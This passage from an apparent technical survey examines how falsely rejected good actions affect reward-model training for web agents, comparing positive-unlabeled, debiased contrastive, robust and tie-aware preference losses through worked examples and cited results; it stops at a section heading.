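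The prior also changes when developers remove samples that match the demonstrated action. If half of the samples are acceptable and 40% match, removing the matches leaves a prior of $(0.5-0.4)/(1-0.4)$, or 17%. Removing them also undermines the derivation, which needs the pool's acceptable actions to have the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. Without the demonstrated action in the pool, the last term subtracts a loss that the middle term no longer contains. Keeping the raw samples, including the matches, would be better. The WebPRM Collection is a poor fit for the method because its creators filtered out the matches and asked one of their models to propose actions that differed from the demonstration.

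A wrong prior does most damage when it is too low. Du Plessis and colleagues show that using an estimate $\hat\kappa$ in their formula is equivalent to minimising

$$(2\hat\kappa - \kappa)\,R_1 + (1-\kappa)\,R_{-1},$$

where $R_1$ is the share of acceptable actions that the model rejects and $R_{-1}$ the share of unacceptable ones that it accepts. If the estimate is half the true prior or less, the model pays no price for rejecting good actions, so it can do best by rejecting everything. The weights also show which prior the model is in effect using:

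| True prior | Estimate | Prior the model in effect uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The filtered datasets for web agents probably belong in the top half of the table, where small errors matter most.

Elkan and Noto's average is one way to estimate the prior. The WebPRM Collection has about 3.3 rejected actions for each demonstrated one. If 10% of the rejected actions were acceptable, about 75% of all acceptable actions would have labels, and a well-calibrated model should give held-out demonstrated actions an average score of about 0.75. But a model that recognises demonstrations by their style will score them close to 1, and the developer will conclude that almost none of the rejected actions were acceptable. The WebPRM Collection carries this risk because a language model wrote the reasons for its demonstrated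 actions after the fact.

Other methods compare the distribution of the labelled examples with that of the pool. *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2016) describes how to estimate the prior when the only labelled examples are positive. All such methods need an extra assumption to determine whether positives are rare or just rarely labelled. Bekker and colleagues explain that the usual assumptions treat as many unlabelled examples as possible as positives. In practice, the methods find the largest share of the pool that could have the same distribution as the labelled examples.

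Demonstrators' habits distort that estimate too. In the camera shop, where demonstrators typed 90% of the time but typing made up 40% of the proposals, the largest such share is $0.4/0.9$, or 44%, while the true share of acceptable proposals is 80%. The third row of the table shows the effect of this error.

Developers can avoid the extra assumption by carrying out a few hundred random actions from the pool and counting those that work. This also yields some true negatives, which a version of the formula can use.

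### When demonstrators have favourites

Suppose the developer does know the prior. For the usual logarithmic loss, without the floor, the best-fitting score for an action is

$$g(a \mid s) = \kappa\,\frac{d(a \mid s)}{q(a \mid s)},$$

capped at 1, where $d$ is the share of demonstrators who choose the action and $q$ its share of the proposals. Preference pairs also rank actions by the ratio $d/q$. So with unlimited data the correction changes how high the scores are, but not their order, apart from ties at the cap.

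If the camera shop's demonstrators typed and opened the menu equally often, both actions would score 1, compared with 0.71 without the correction. But when they type nine times out of ten, the menu scores $0.8 \times 0.1/0.4 = 0.2$. If nobody opens it, the menu scores 0, like the irrelevant link.

The floor changes this calculation but doesn't solve the problem. When typing is much more common in the demonstrations than in the pool, a very high score for typing can push the last two terms down to the floor. The loss then hardly restricts the other scores, so the menu may score well, but so may the irrelevant link. Xu and Denil (2019) point out in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* that the method encourages the model to accept some share of the pool, but that which examples it accepts depends on which ones it treats as similar to the positives.

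Bekker and colleagues drop the random-selection assumption and give each acceptable action its own probability of being labelled, called its propensity $e(x)$. If people demonstrate an acceptable menu click one time in ten, each menu click in the demonstrations represents ten acceptable ones, nine of which went unlabelled. The developer weights the labelled click by $1/e = 10$ as a positive example and adds a copy as a negative example with weight $1 - 1/e = -9$. The negative weight cancels the loss from the nine unlabelled clicks, which are treated as negatives. With the true propensities, the estimated loss is correct on average. With estimates $\hat e$, the error for each acceptable action is proportional to $1 - e/\hat e$. If the true propensity is 0.1, this factor is 0.5 for an estimate of 0.2 and −1 for an estimate of 0.05, so halving the propensity produces twice as large an error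 as doubling it.

Weighting cannot help an action that nobody demonstrates, and the data alone cannot reveal the propensities if every action may have its own. Bekker and colleagues therefore let the propensity depend on fewer features than acceptability does. For a web agent, it might depend only on whether the action is a click, a scroll or typing. Their algorithm alternates between using the current propensities to estimate which unlabelled actions are acceptable and using those estimates to update both the classifier and the propensities. An unlabelled action that the classifier rates at 0.8 has a 78% chance of being acceptable if its propensity is 0.1, but only 29% if its propensity is 0.9, because people would then be expected to demonstrate the action if it worked.

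This would correct for a general preference for typing over clicking, but not for demonstrators who click on some useful links and ignore others. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* describes the same difficulty in more recent methods, which either have to estimate propensities or make overly restrictive assumptions about how examples get their labels. It proposes a new, more general assumption.

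### Why a good imitator earns a low reward

Researchers first tried the correction on agents in simulated environments. Most of this work started from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns a reward for behaviour that looks like the expert's. The reward is $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's score.

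At first the agent fails at everything, so its attempts are genuine negatives. As it improves, more of them succeed, but the discriminator keeps training on all of them as negatives. If the agent behaved exactly like the expert, a discriminator with unlimited data could do no better than $D = 0.5$, which gives a reward of 0.69. With a limited set of demonstrations, the discriminator can lower its loss by memorising them or by using irrelevant details such as the lighting. If $D$ falls to 0.01 on the agent's successful attempts, their reward falls to about 0.01, and the agent gets no more reward for succeeding than for failing. An agent that succeeds by its own route has the same problem even with unlimited data, because its route does differ from the expert's.

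Xu and Denil replaced GAIL's loss with the positive-unlabeled one, treating expert behaviour as positive and the agent's as unlabeled. They tried it on a two-legged walker and on a simulated robot arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack one cube on another. The discriminator received only camera images and learned from 50 expert runs each for walking and lifting, and 200 for stacking.

All versions came close to the expert on the walker. On lifting, GAIL without regularisation overfitted from the start and the agent learned nothing. GAIL with heavy image augmentation did better, but the version with the floor learned faster and came close to the expert. On stacking, the augmented GAIL discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The corrected version finished well ahead but short of the best possible performance.

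The discriminators' scores support Xu and Denil's explanation. On the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer of the expert's other runs. The corrected discriminator accepted both sets throughout and still rejected known failures.

Xu and Denil chose the prior by trial and error. A prior of 0.5 worked best on the lifting task. The discriminator classed everything as failure when the prior was low and as success when it was high. The right prior should also rise as the agent improves, as they acknowledge, but they kept it fixed. They report, as a point in the method's favour, that the share of the agent's behaviour classed as successful ended up close to the prior. This is weak evidence, because the prior is part of the loss and pushes the share towards that value.

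### Removing the false negatives outright

In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) measured the harm more directly. They used BabyAI, the grid world with written instructions in which Ko and colleagues later counted strategies. In one version of GAIL, they used BabyAI's check of whether an attempt succeeded only to remove successful attempts from the discriminator's negatives, and did not give the agent the result.

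They also tried a repair that doesn't need the check. They paired each of the agent's attempts with an instruction for a different task, which the attempt almost certainly failed to carry out, and used those pairs as negatives. They trained a second discriminator to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. The numbers of demonstrations are rounded.

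| Task | Demonstrations | Plain imitation | GAIL | GAIL without false negatives | GAIL with mismatched instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 2,000 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| Go to an object | 15,600 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Find an object by its location | 5,500 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| Find an object by its location | 44,000 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
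| Put one object next to another | 3,900 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |
| Put one object next to another | 31,000 | 77.9 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 99.6 |

With the fewest demonstrations, removing the false negatives raised success by 38 to 47 points. This comes close to the controlled comparison that has not yet been done for web agents, and it is strong evidence that false negatives can severely reduce an agent's success. But the study measured only success, so it doesn't show whether the agents also kept more than one way of doing each task.

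The harm is probably smaller for a fixed dataset of web actions. GAIL's negatives come from the agent as it learns, so once it succeeds in 90% of its attempts, 90% of the new negatives are false. In a dataset like the WebPRM Collection, the share of false negatives stays the same throughout training and is likely far lower. A developer who keeps drawing rejected actions from the current policy, as Chen and Yuille do, is closer to GAIL's situation.

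Mismatched instructions would be harder to use for single steps than for whole attempts. An attempt to reach the yellow key is clearly a failure if the instruction was to reach the red ball. But clicking on a shop's search box is a good first step for hundreds of instructions, so pairing the click with a different instruction may produce another false negative.

### Learning from stored attempts

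Datasets of recorded steps have more in common with offline learning, in which the agent cannot try anything new during training. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on a few demonstrations and a large store of mixed attempts. They used the model to score every recorded step, then trained a policy on the scores. For each of four simulated robot-arm tasks, they had 8,000 attempts and treated between 161 and 298 of the successful ones as demonstrations.

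The table shows the average returns for two of the tasks, sliding a block and stacking a toy banana. All runs used the same policy training and differed only in where the rewards came from.

| Source of the rewards | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every demonstrated state, 0 for every other | 58 | 208 |
| Reward model with the pool as negative | 173 | 232 |
| Reward model with the positive-unlabeled loss | 214 | 257 |
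| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

The method in the first row treats the labels as correct, much as a matching reward does. On the sliding task, most of the improvement came from simply training a reward model, with augmented images and half of the pool held back to limit overfitting. The positive-unlabeled loss added another 41 points there and 25 on the banana task. These gains are useful, but the standard deviations across three runs were 13 points on the sliding task and 7 or 8 on the banana task. Another method, which keeps the reward model from identifying demonstrations by their opening moments, did about as well as the positive-unlabeled loss on the sliding task (224) but much worse on the banana task (178).

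Żołna and colleagues set the prior to 0.5 in every experiment. They put the share of successful attempts at about 25%, although the number of demonstrations they drew suggests closer to 60% for the banana task. In another test, on simulated bodies such as a walker and a fish, they doubled the data by adding poor attempts, which must have lowered the true prior. With the prior still at 0.5, the agent's score rose by 10% on one task, barely changed on another, and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. The method can evidently work with a rough prior on some tasks, but it is hard to know in advance which ones.

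Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, use the positive-unlabeled loss mainly to find safe negatives. They train a first discriminator with the floor and a prior of 0.2, then rank the stored runs by their average score. The lowest 80% become the negatives for a second discriminator. They leave the top 20% out of its training data, so a good run that ranks in that group is not treated as a negative. The policy then imitates the stored actions, with more weight on those that lead to states the second discriminator scores highly.

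In their standard setting, Yan and colleagues used one expert run as the demonstration and a pool of 200,000 expert steps and a million random ones, so the true prior was about 17%. In a harder setting, they kept only 40,000 expert steps, about 4% of the pool, but left the assumed prior at 0.2. On four simulated bodies, their method still beat plain imitation, two methods that match the states an expert visits, and the reward-model approach of Żołna and colleagues. On a kitchen task and a maze, it did about as well as the best of them. It was also the most stable method when Yan and colleagues deleted up to half of the recorded steps.

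The prior may have mattered so little because the ranking step only has to place expert runs above random ones, and these are very easy to tell apart in the four main environments. On a web page, the first scorer would have to separate a useful menu from an irrelevant link when people seldom click on either. If it has learned the demonstrators' habits, it will score both low, and the menu will end up among the safe negatives.

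All these methods assume the demonstrations are correct. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) instead treats the demonstrations as the mixed pool, because some may be poor. It uses the agent's own behaviour to represent the poor part and puts the same kind of floor on the discriminator's loss. This would suit a dataset with many wrong demonstrations, such as AndroidControl, but it doesn't help with good actions among the rejected ones.

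### Language models since 2025

Recent papers apply the method to language models. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) uses the unbiased loss to adapt a model to individual users when there are examples of what they like but no representative set of what they dislike. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) draws on the same literature to train reward models, and *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses the method for medical reports.

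*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive--Unlabeled Learning* (2026) treats pairs of answers as positive if people have confirmed the preference and as unlabelled otherwise. It leaves out ties because its method needs a winner and a loser. That would be a serious limitation for agents, since a step-level pair is a tie when the rejected action is as good as the chosen one.

None of these four papers covers agent steps, and there seems to be no published test of positive-unlabeled learning on step-level labels for web or phone agents. Such a test would probably involve a small class prior and good actions that look much like bad ones. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) proposes a loss for classifiers when positives are scarce and some are hard to separate from the negatives.

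## Contrastive and pairwise losses that allow for false negatives

The positive-unlabeled loss scores one action at a time, but many models learn by comparing actions. Some comparison losses allow for false negatives by subtracting the penalty that acceptable actions are expected to contribute, and others by assuming that a known share of the labels is reversed. Either method can work when its assumptions hold. But when each state has only one demonstrated action, some of these losses penalize a good undemonstrated action more than the ordinary loss does.

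### The demonstrated action against its rivals

A contrastive loss compares one right answer with several wrong ones. For an agent, the state is the query, the demonstrated action is the positive, and $N$ sampled actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$ are the negatives:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r(s,a^+)}}{e^{r(s,a^+)} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r(s,a_i)}}.$$

With a single negative, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. With more, training lowers each negative's score in proportion to its share of the denominator, so the gradient on a negative that scores 3 is about 20 times the gradient on one that scores 0. Training therefore lowers the score of an acceptable action mislabeled as a negative most when the model already rates that action highly.

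If developers know several good actions for a state, they can put all of them in the numerator, as Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *EVOKE*. Usually, though, they know only what the demonstrator did, which makes the problem harder.

### Subtracting the expected positives

In *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020) used random images as negatives, and some of these showed the same kind of object as the query. They removed the resulting error with the algebra behind the positive-unlabeled loss.

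For agents, $\kappa$ is again the class prior, and the average of $e^r$ over the pool $U$ splits into acceptable actions $P$ and unacceptable ones $N^-$:

$$\mathbb{E}_U[e^r] = \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_P[e^r] + (1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}_{N^-}[e^r].$$

An ideal loss would use only the last average. Solving for it, and replacing the other two averages with $N$ proposals $u_i$ and $M$ known positives $v_j$, gives

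$$g = \max\left\{\frac{1}{1-\kappa}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e^{r(s,u_i)} - \kappa\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^M e^{r(s,v_j)}\right),\; e^{-1/t}\right\}.$$

The debiased loss replaces the sum over negatives with $N g$. The floor keeps the loss from taking the logarithm of a negative number. In Chuang and colleagues' setting, a score is a cosine similarity divided by a temperature $t$, so no action can score below $-1/t$ and the true average cannot fall below $e^{-1/t}$. Many reward models have unbounded scores, so their developers would have to choose a floor themselves.

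In the camera shop example, two of the five proposals type into the search box, two open the "Cameras" menu and one clicks on the irrelevant link. Four of the five are acceptable, so $\kappa = 0.8$. With $t = 0.5$, scores lie between −2 and 2. If typing and opening the menu both score 1 and clicking on the link scores 0, the ordinary negative term is $4e^1 + e^0 = 11.9$.

Now suppose the developer knows both good actions. The average over the pool is 2.37. Subtracting $0.8 \times 2.72 = 2.17$ leaves 0.20, and dividing by 0.2 gives 1.00. This is exactly $e^0$, the link's contribution, so $Ng = 5$, as if all five proposals had been the irrelevant link.

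If the demonstrator typed and the developer knows nothing else, $g$ still equals 1.00, because typing and the menu happen to have the same score. But training now moves the scores in a completely different direction. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the three scores at this point. A positive number means that the loss raises the score.

| Loss | Typing | Menu | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
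| Ordinary contrastive loss | +0.44 | −0.37 | −0.07 |
| Debiased, both good actions known | +0.65 | 0 | −0.65 |
| Debiased, only typing known | +4.17 | −3.52 | −0.65 |
| Debiased, only typing known, prior set to 0.1 | +0.50 | −0.42 | −0.08 |

The correction works as intended when both good actions are known. When only one is known, it pushes the menu down more than nine times as hard as the ordinary loss does, because the formula subtracts four copies of typing, although the pool contains only two, and no copies of the menu. Dividing by $1-\kappa$ then multiplies this mismatch by five.

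The floor on $g$ limits how far the menu's score falls. If the scores move in proportion to these pushes, $g$ reaches its floor of 0.135 once typing has gained about 0.08 and the menu has lost about 0.07. After that, the loss hardly changes any score except typing's. The floor protects bad actions equally. If all three actions had started at 1, the menu would have lost about 0.17 before the floor took effect and the link only about 0.08, because the policy proposes the menu twice as often.

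More demonstrations of the same state help only as far as they show the menu. If nine in ten demonstrators type and one in ten opens the menu, the bracket in the formula averages

$$-0.32\,e^{r(\text{typing})} + 0.32\,e^{r(\text{menu})} + 0.2\,e^{r(\text{link})}.$$

The menu's coefficient should be zero, and would be if demonstrators chose the two actions equally often. The loss therefore depends on the random-selection assumption, as the positive-unlabeled loss does.

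A second positive is easy to make from an image, since cropping or recolouring a photograph of a dog gives another photograph of a dog. The equivalent for an agent might be to reword the search query, but that only yields another way of typing, never a menu click. Chuang and colleagues found that even one extra positive noticeably raised accuracy on STL10, a set of photographs. They also bound the error from using finite samples, and the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ and $1/\sqrt{M}$. For the camera shop's five proposals and one positive, the bound is about 35, but the loss itself can hardly exceed 5 at the temperature their theorem assumes, so the bound offers no guarantee at this scale.

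Their experiments cover much easier conditions. Most used hundreds of negatives and a prior of 0.1 or less, at which dividing by $1-\kappa$ changes little. With one positive, the debiased loss raised accuracy by 4.26 percentage points on STL10 and from 73.6% to 74.6% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It also improved results on four of six tests of sentence representations.

Chuang and colleagues also tested the loss on six simulated control tasks, where it compared camera images rather than actions. They report an improvement on every task, but they used the best setting for each. With the prior fixed at 0.1 and one positive, the score rose on four tasks and fell on two, and on most of the six the difference was within the spread between runs.

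Two later papers revise the method. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) replaces the constant prior with one that varies between examples, which would suit agents, whose prior differs from page to page. *I-Con* (2025) argues that after the subtraction the model's output is no longer a probability distribution, so it makes the target less certain instead. For an agent, the target might give the demonstrated action 80% and each of four alternatives 5%. Training would then stop once the demonstrated action's score was $\ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.8$ above the others, whereas the ordinary loss would keep widening the gap without limit. The menu and the link would end up with equal scores, since the target gives them the same probability.

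### The hardest negatives

A negative that the model already scores low adds almost nothing to training. Developers therefore look for hard negatives, which are rejected examples that the model scores close to the correct one. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) gives each negative a weight proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ here sets the hardness. With $\beta = 0$, all negatives count equally and the method reduces to the debiased loss. Reweighting needs only two extra lines of code because it uses samples the developer already has.

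Hard negatives raised accuracy more than debiasing alone did. On tinyImageNet, another set of photographs, accuracy was 53.4% with the ordinary loss, 53.7% with debiasing and 57.0% with hard negatives. On STL10, training with hard negatives took 60 passes through the data to match the result of 400 passes of ordinary training.

Giving more weight to hard negatives is risky because the examples closest to the positive are also the most likely to be positives themselves. Suppose that 10% of an agent's sampled alternatives are acceptable, and that the model has learned enough to score acceptable actions 1.5 and the rest 0. With equal weights, false negatives make up 10% of the negative weight. At $\beta = 1$, each acceptable action counts $e^{1.5} = 4.5$ times as much as a bad one, which raises their share to 33%. At $\beta = 2$ it is 69%. The problem gets worse as the model separates good actions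 from bad ones more clearly, because the negatives it scores highest are then mostly good actions. Chen and Yuille's Agentic-DPO is close to the extreme case of this weighting, since it rejects the most likely action that differs from the expert's.

Robinson and colleagues found evidence of this trade-off. On images, performance stopped improving and then fell as they raised $\beta$. When they used the true class labels to supply the positives for the correction, performance kept improving until it levelled off. The subtraction removes nearly all the false negatives when it uses true positives, but only some when it uses cropped and recoloured copies. On STL10, hard negatives and debiasing together did better than either alone. But in the tests on sentences, any prior above zero caused numerical problems, so they ran hard negatives without the correction.

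### Seventy per cent of the top results

Search researchers met the same problem earlier, at a scale that let them measure it. In dense retrieval, a model turns questions and text passages into vectors and returns the passages closest to the question. The question corresponds to the state, and the passages to the actions. MS MARCO, a dataset of real search questions, has 8.8 million passages, but on average only 1.1 are labelled relevant to each question. Developers treat all the others as irrelevant.

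Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, read the unlabelled top results for 100 questions and found that about 70% were relevant or highly relevant. They then trained retrievers with different negatives and measured MRR@10, which is higher when a system ranks the labelled passage nearer the top of its first ten results.

| Negatives | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| Passages that belong to other questions | 33.3 |
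| Top results, unfiltered | 26.0 |
| Top results, filtered | 36.4 |

Qu and colleagues found that training with unfiltered hard negatives gave worse results than training without hard negatives, and that training with filtered ones gave the best results. They filtered with a cross-encoder, a slower and more accurate model that reads the question and the passage together. They kept a top result as a negative only if the cross-encoder scored it below 0.1, and they used passages that scored above 0.9 as new positives. They checked a selection of both by hand and found more than 90% of the labels correct.

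The cross-encoder was also trained on the faulty labels. It probably still worked because its training negatives were sampled at random from the top 1,000 results, where relevant passages are much rarer than at the very top. An agent's developers could copy this approach by sampling the filter's training negatives from a broad, mediocre policy. But a filter trained on the demonstrations would still reflect the demonstrators' habits and keep the "Cameras" menu as a negative if no demonstrator opens it.

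Later work filters with language models, which bring knowledge from outside the labels. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to find possible false negatives in seven retrieval datasets and GPT-4o to check them. They report that up to 56% of MS MARCO's training questions had at least one false negative, though the counts in their table give 67%. Each question had 25 hard negatives, and most affected questions had only one false negative, so probably only 4% to 7% of individual negatives were false. This is far below Qu and colleagues' 70% because the two teams sampled different passages.

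Thakur and colleagues compared three uses of these findings. The scores are averages over 16 retrieval tests of nDCG@10, which measures how well the first ten results are ordered on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column covers the seven tests from subject areas absent from the training data.

| Treatment of the false negatives | All 16 tests | Seven unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 0.508 | 0.425 |
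| Discard the whole training example | 0.506 | 0.423 |
| Discard only the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.431 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.445 |

Relabelling false negatives as positives worked best, with the clearest advantage on unfamiliar subjects. Like discarding them, it stops them from doing harm, but it also shows the model a second kind of right answer. With a larger retriever, discarding them did not improve the score (0.502 against 0.504), while relabelling raised it to 0.518.

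Relabelling negatives with a judge model helps only if the judge is accurate enough. In *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an open model copied out the sentence in each passage that answered the question, then ranked these sentences. *ARHN* relabelled passages that ranked above the labelled one as positives, dropped those that ranked lower but still held some answer, and kept those without an answer as negatives. The same 16-test average rose from 0.508 to 0.521 with a 32-billion-parameter judge but fell to 0.501 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge turned too many negatives into positives, 31% compared with 16% for the larger one.

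Even the larger judge agreed only moderately with people, with a kappa of 0.37 on 500 question-passage pairs (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). These were difficult cases, because Choi and colleagues had chosen questions with at least one relabelled passage. A judge can evidently be wrong quite often and still improve the data, as long as the original labels are worse.

### Pairs with a known flip rate

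In the simplest noise model for preference pairs, each pair has a true order, and the dataset reverses it with probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate. The margin between the two scores is $m = r(s,a^+) - r(s,a^-)$, and the ordinary loss is $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compares two corrections for direct preference optimization, both of which also work for a separate reward model.

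Label smoothing trains on both orders at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

Its slope is $\sigma(m) - (1-\varepsilon)$, which is zero when $\sigma(m) = 1-\varepsilon$. Training therefore stops widening the margin at

$$m = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

or about 2.2 for a flip rate of 0.1. If every demonstrator in the camera shop types, the ordinary loss drives the menu's score down without limit, and smoothing halts it 2.2 below typing. It halts the irrelevant link at the same distance, so the reward model still cannot tell the two apart.

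In direct preference optimization, this limit is looser than it looks. The margin is $\beta$ times a difference of log-probabilities, where $\beta$ is the strength of the tie to the reference policy. With a typical $\beta$ of 0.1, a margin of 2.2 lets that difference grow to 22. The odds of typing rather than using the menu could therefore rise about 3.5 billion-fold before smoothing stopped the change. In practice, training will probably end before the odds rise that far.

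The second correction tries to recover the clean loss. Suppose we use $A\,\ell(m) + B\,\ell(-m)$ on each observed pair. If $m$ is now the margin in the true order, the average over correct and flipped labels is

$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon B\big]\,\ell(m) + \big[(1-\varepsilon)B + \varepsilon A\big]\,\ell(-m).$$

For this to equal $\ell(m)$, the first bracket must be 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives

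$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The robust version subtracts the reversed loss, which smoothing adds. With a flip rate of 0.1, it gives the ordinary loss a weight of 1.125 and the reversed loss a weight of −0.125. At a margin of zero, the ordinary loss pushes the two scores apart with strength 0.5, smoothing with 0.4 and the robust loss with 0.625. At a margin of 2.2, these strengths fall to 0.1, 0 and 0.225. The robust loss's push never falls below 0.125, however wide the margin.

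On a pair whose label is wrong, the robust loss thus pushes harder in the wrong direction than the ordinary one. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that correct labels outnumber flipped ones, so the errors cancel on average. Because it relies on this averaging, robust training needs more data. By their analysis, it needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as clean training, which is 1.6 times at a flip rate $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and 25 times at 0.4.

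Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on film reviews. A small language model, GPT-2 large, continued the openings of reviews, and a sentiment classifier decided which of two continuations was more positive. They then reversed 40% of the labels at random. The table gives the average score of the trained model's reviews, where 1 is fully positive. For the right-hand column, they first trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning.

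| Training | Direct preference optimization | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, smoothed loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Smoothing may have done badly in the first column because it shrinks a margin that label noise has already made small. With 40% of labels flipped, the margin that minimizes the ordinary loss is only $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. Smoothing at the same rate mixes the labels a second time, so the preferred review gets only $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of the weight, and the best margin shrinks to 0.08. This calculation does not explain why smoothing helped the separate reward model.

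The robust loss also outperformed ordinary training and smoothing on Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an assistant, where nobody knows the true flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four rates and found that 0.1 worked best. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary training improved the win rate over the starting model by 45.8%, smoothing by 39.2% and the robust loss by 51.2%.

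The film-review test met the method's assumptions by design. The flips were random and equally likely for every pair, and their rate was known. Chowdhury and colleagues had also discarded every pair whose reviews scored within 0.1 of each other. A developer who trains on demonstrations has many such pairs and no reliable way to find them.

### When neither action is better

Typing and opening the menu serve the user equally well, so the pair has no true order for a flip to reverse, and the right margin is zero. If demonstrators chose between the two at random, the labels would balance and all three losses would give that margin, but demonstrators' habits make the labels uneven. The table shows where the margin settles at a flip rate of 0.1 if the policy proposes both actions equally often.

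| Loss | Nine in ten demonstrators type | Every demonstrator types |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2 | No limit |
| Smoothed | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Robust | No limit | No limit |

The robust result in the middle column is the most troubling. The one in ten demonstrators who opened the menu provide the only evidence in the data that the menu works, and the robust loss cancels out their choices as labelling errors.

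No single flip rate suits a dataset that mixes equal pairs with clear ones. Suppose 10% of the pairs are equal and the label always favours the demonstrated action. Counting half of the equal pairs as flipped gives a rate of 0.05. Smoothing would then allow a margin of 2.9 on every pair, which is too much for the equal pairs and may be too little for the rest. A rate of 0.5 would hold the margin at zero for equal pairs, but the model would learn nothing from the others, and the robust formula would divide by zero.

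Statisticians solved a version of this problem long ago by adding a third outcome. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 gives the probability of a tie as

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{m/2} + e^{-m/2} + \nu},$$

where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. The two wins have probabilities proportional to $e^{m/2}$ and $e^{-m/2}$. With $\nu = 1$ and a margin of zero, each of the three outcomes has a probability of one third. At a margin of 2.2, a tie has a probability of 23%. The loss on a pair labelled as a tie is smallest at a margin of zero, so training pulls the two scores together. An earlier model by Rao and Kupper, from 1967, reaches a similar result with a threshold, so that one option has to be clearly ahead before it is likely to win.

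Jinghong Chen and others built both models into direct preference optimization in 2024 and tested them on translation and summarisation. Adding tied pairs to the data worsened task performance with ordinary direct preference optimization, but not with the tie-aware versions. The ties also kept the trained policy closer to the reference policy. This is encouraging for agents because staying close to the reference would preserve some of the routes that the original model knew. Ko and colleagues' loss, which widened the range of successful strategies, is based on a similar idea.

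A tie-aware loss needs pairs labelled as ties, but the WebPRM Collection records every pair as a win for the demonstrated action. Trained only on wins, the loss still favours an ever wider margin. A developer could read each label more cautiously, as "the demonstrated action was no worse". Under the Rao-Kupper model this turns the loss into $-\log\sigma(m + \ln\theta)$, where $\theta$ is at least 1 and grows with the tie threshold. With $\theta = 2$, the gradient's magnitude at a margin of zero falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The loss still always pushes the margin wider, so the menu's score still drifts down.

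### What each loss needs to know

The losses differ in the facts that a developer must supply and in how they treat an acceptable action that nobody demonstrated.

| Loss | What the developer must know | Effect on an acceptable action that nobody demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive or pairwise | Nothing further | Pushes it down without limit |
| Debiased contrastive | The class prior in each state, and a fair sample of acceptable actions | Can push it down harder at first, then leaves it alone at the floor, along with bad actions |
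| Debiased, with hard negatives | The same, and a suitable hardness | Pushes hardest if the model already rates it highly |
| Smoothed pairwise | A rough flip rate | Stops at a fixed distance below the demonstrated action, level with bad actions |
| Robust pairwise | A flip rate that holds for every pair | Pushes it down harder than the ordinary loss, without limit |
| Tie-aware pairwise | Which pairs are ties | Pulls it level with the demonstrated action, once someone has labelled the tie |

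Smoothing is the safest of these for a dataset with one demonstration per state and no further labels. A wrong guess at the flip rate only moves the stopping point, which is 2.9 at a rate of 0.05 and 1.4 at 0.2. Ranking the menu above the irrelevant link requires a judgement about the menu, from a person, a capable model or a trial run in the shop. A developer who has that judgement can relabel the action, which worked better in retrieval than discarding it.

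## Experiments that correct the labels

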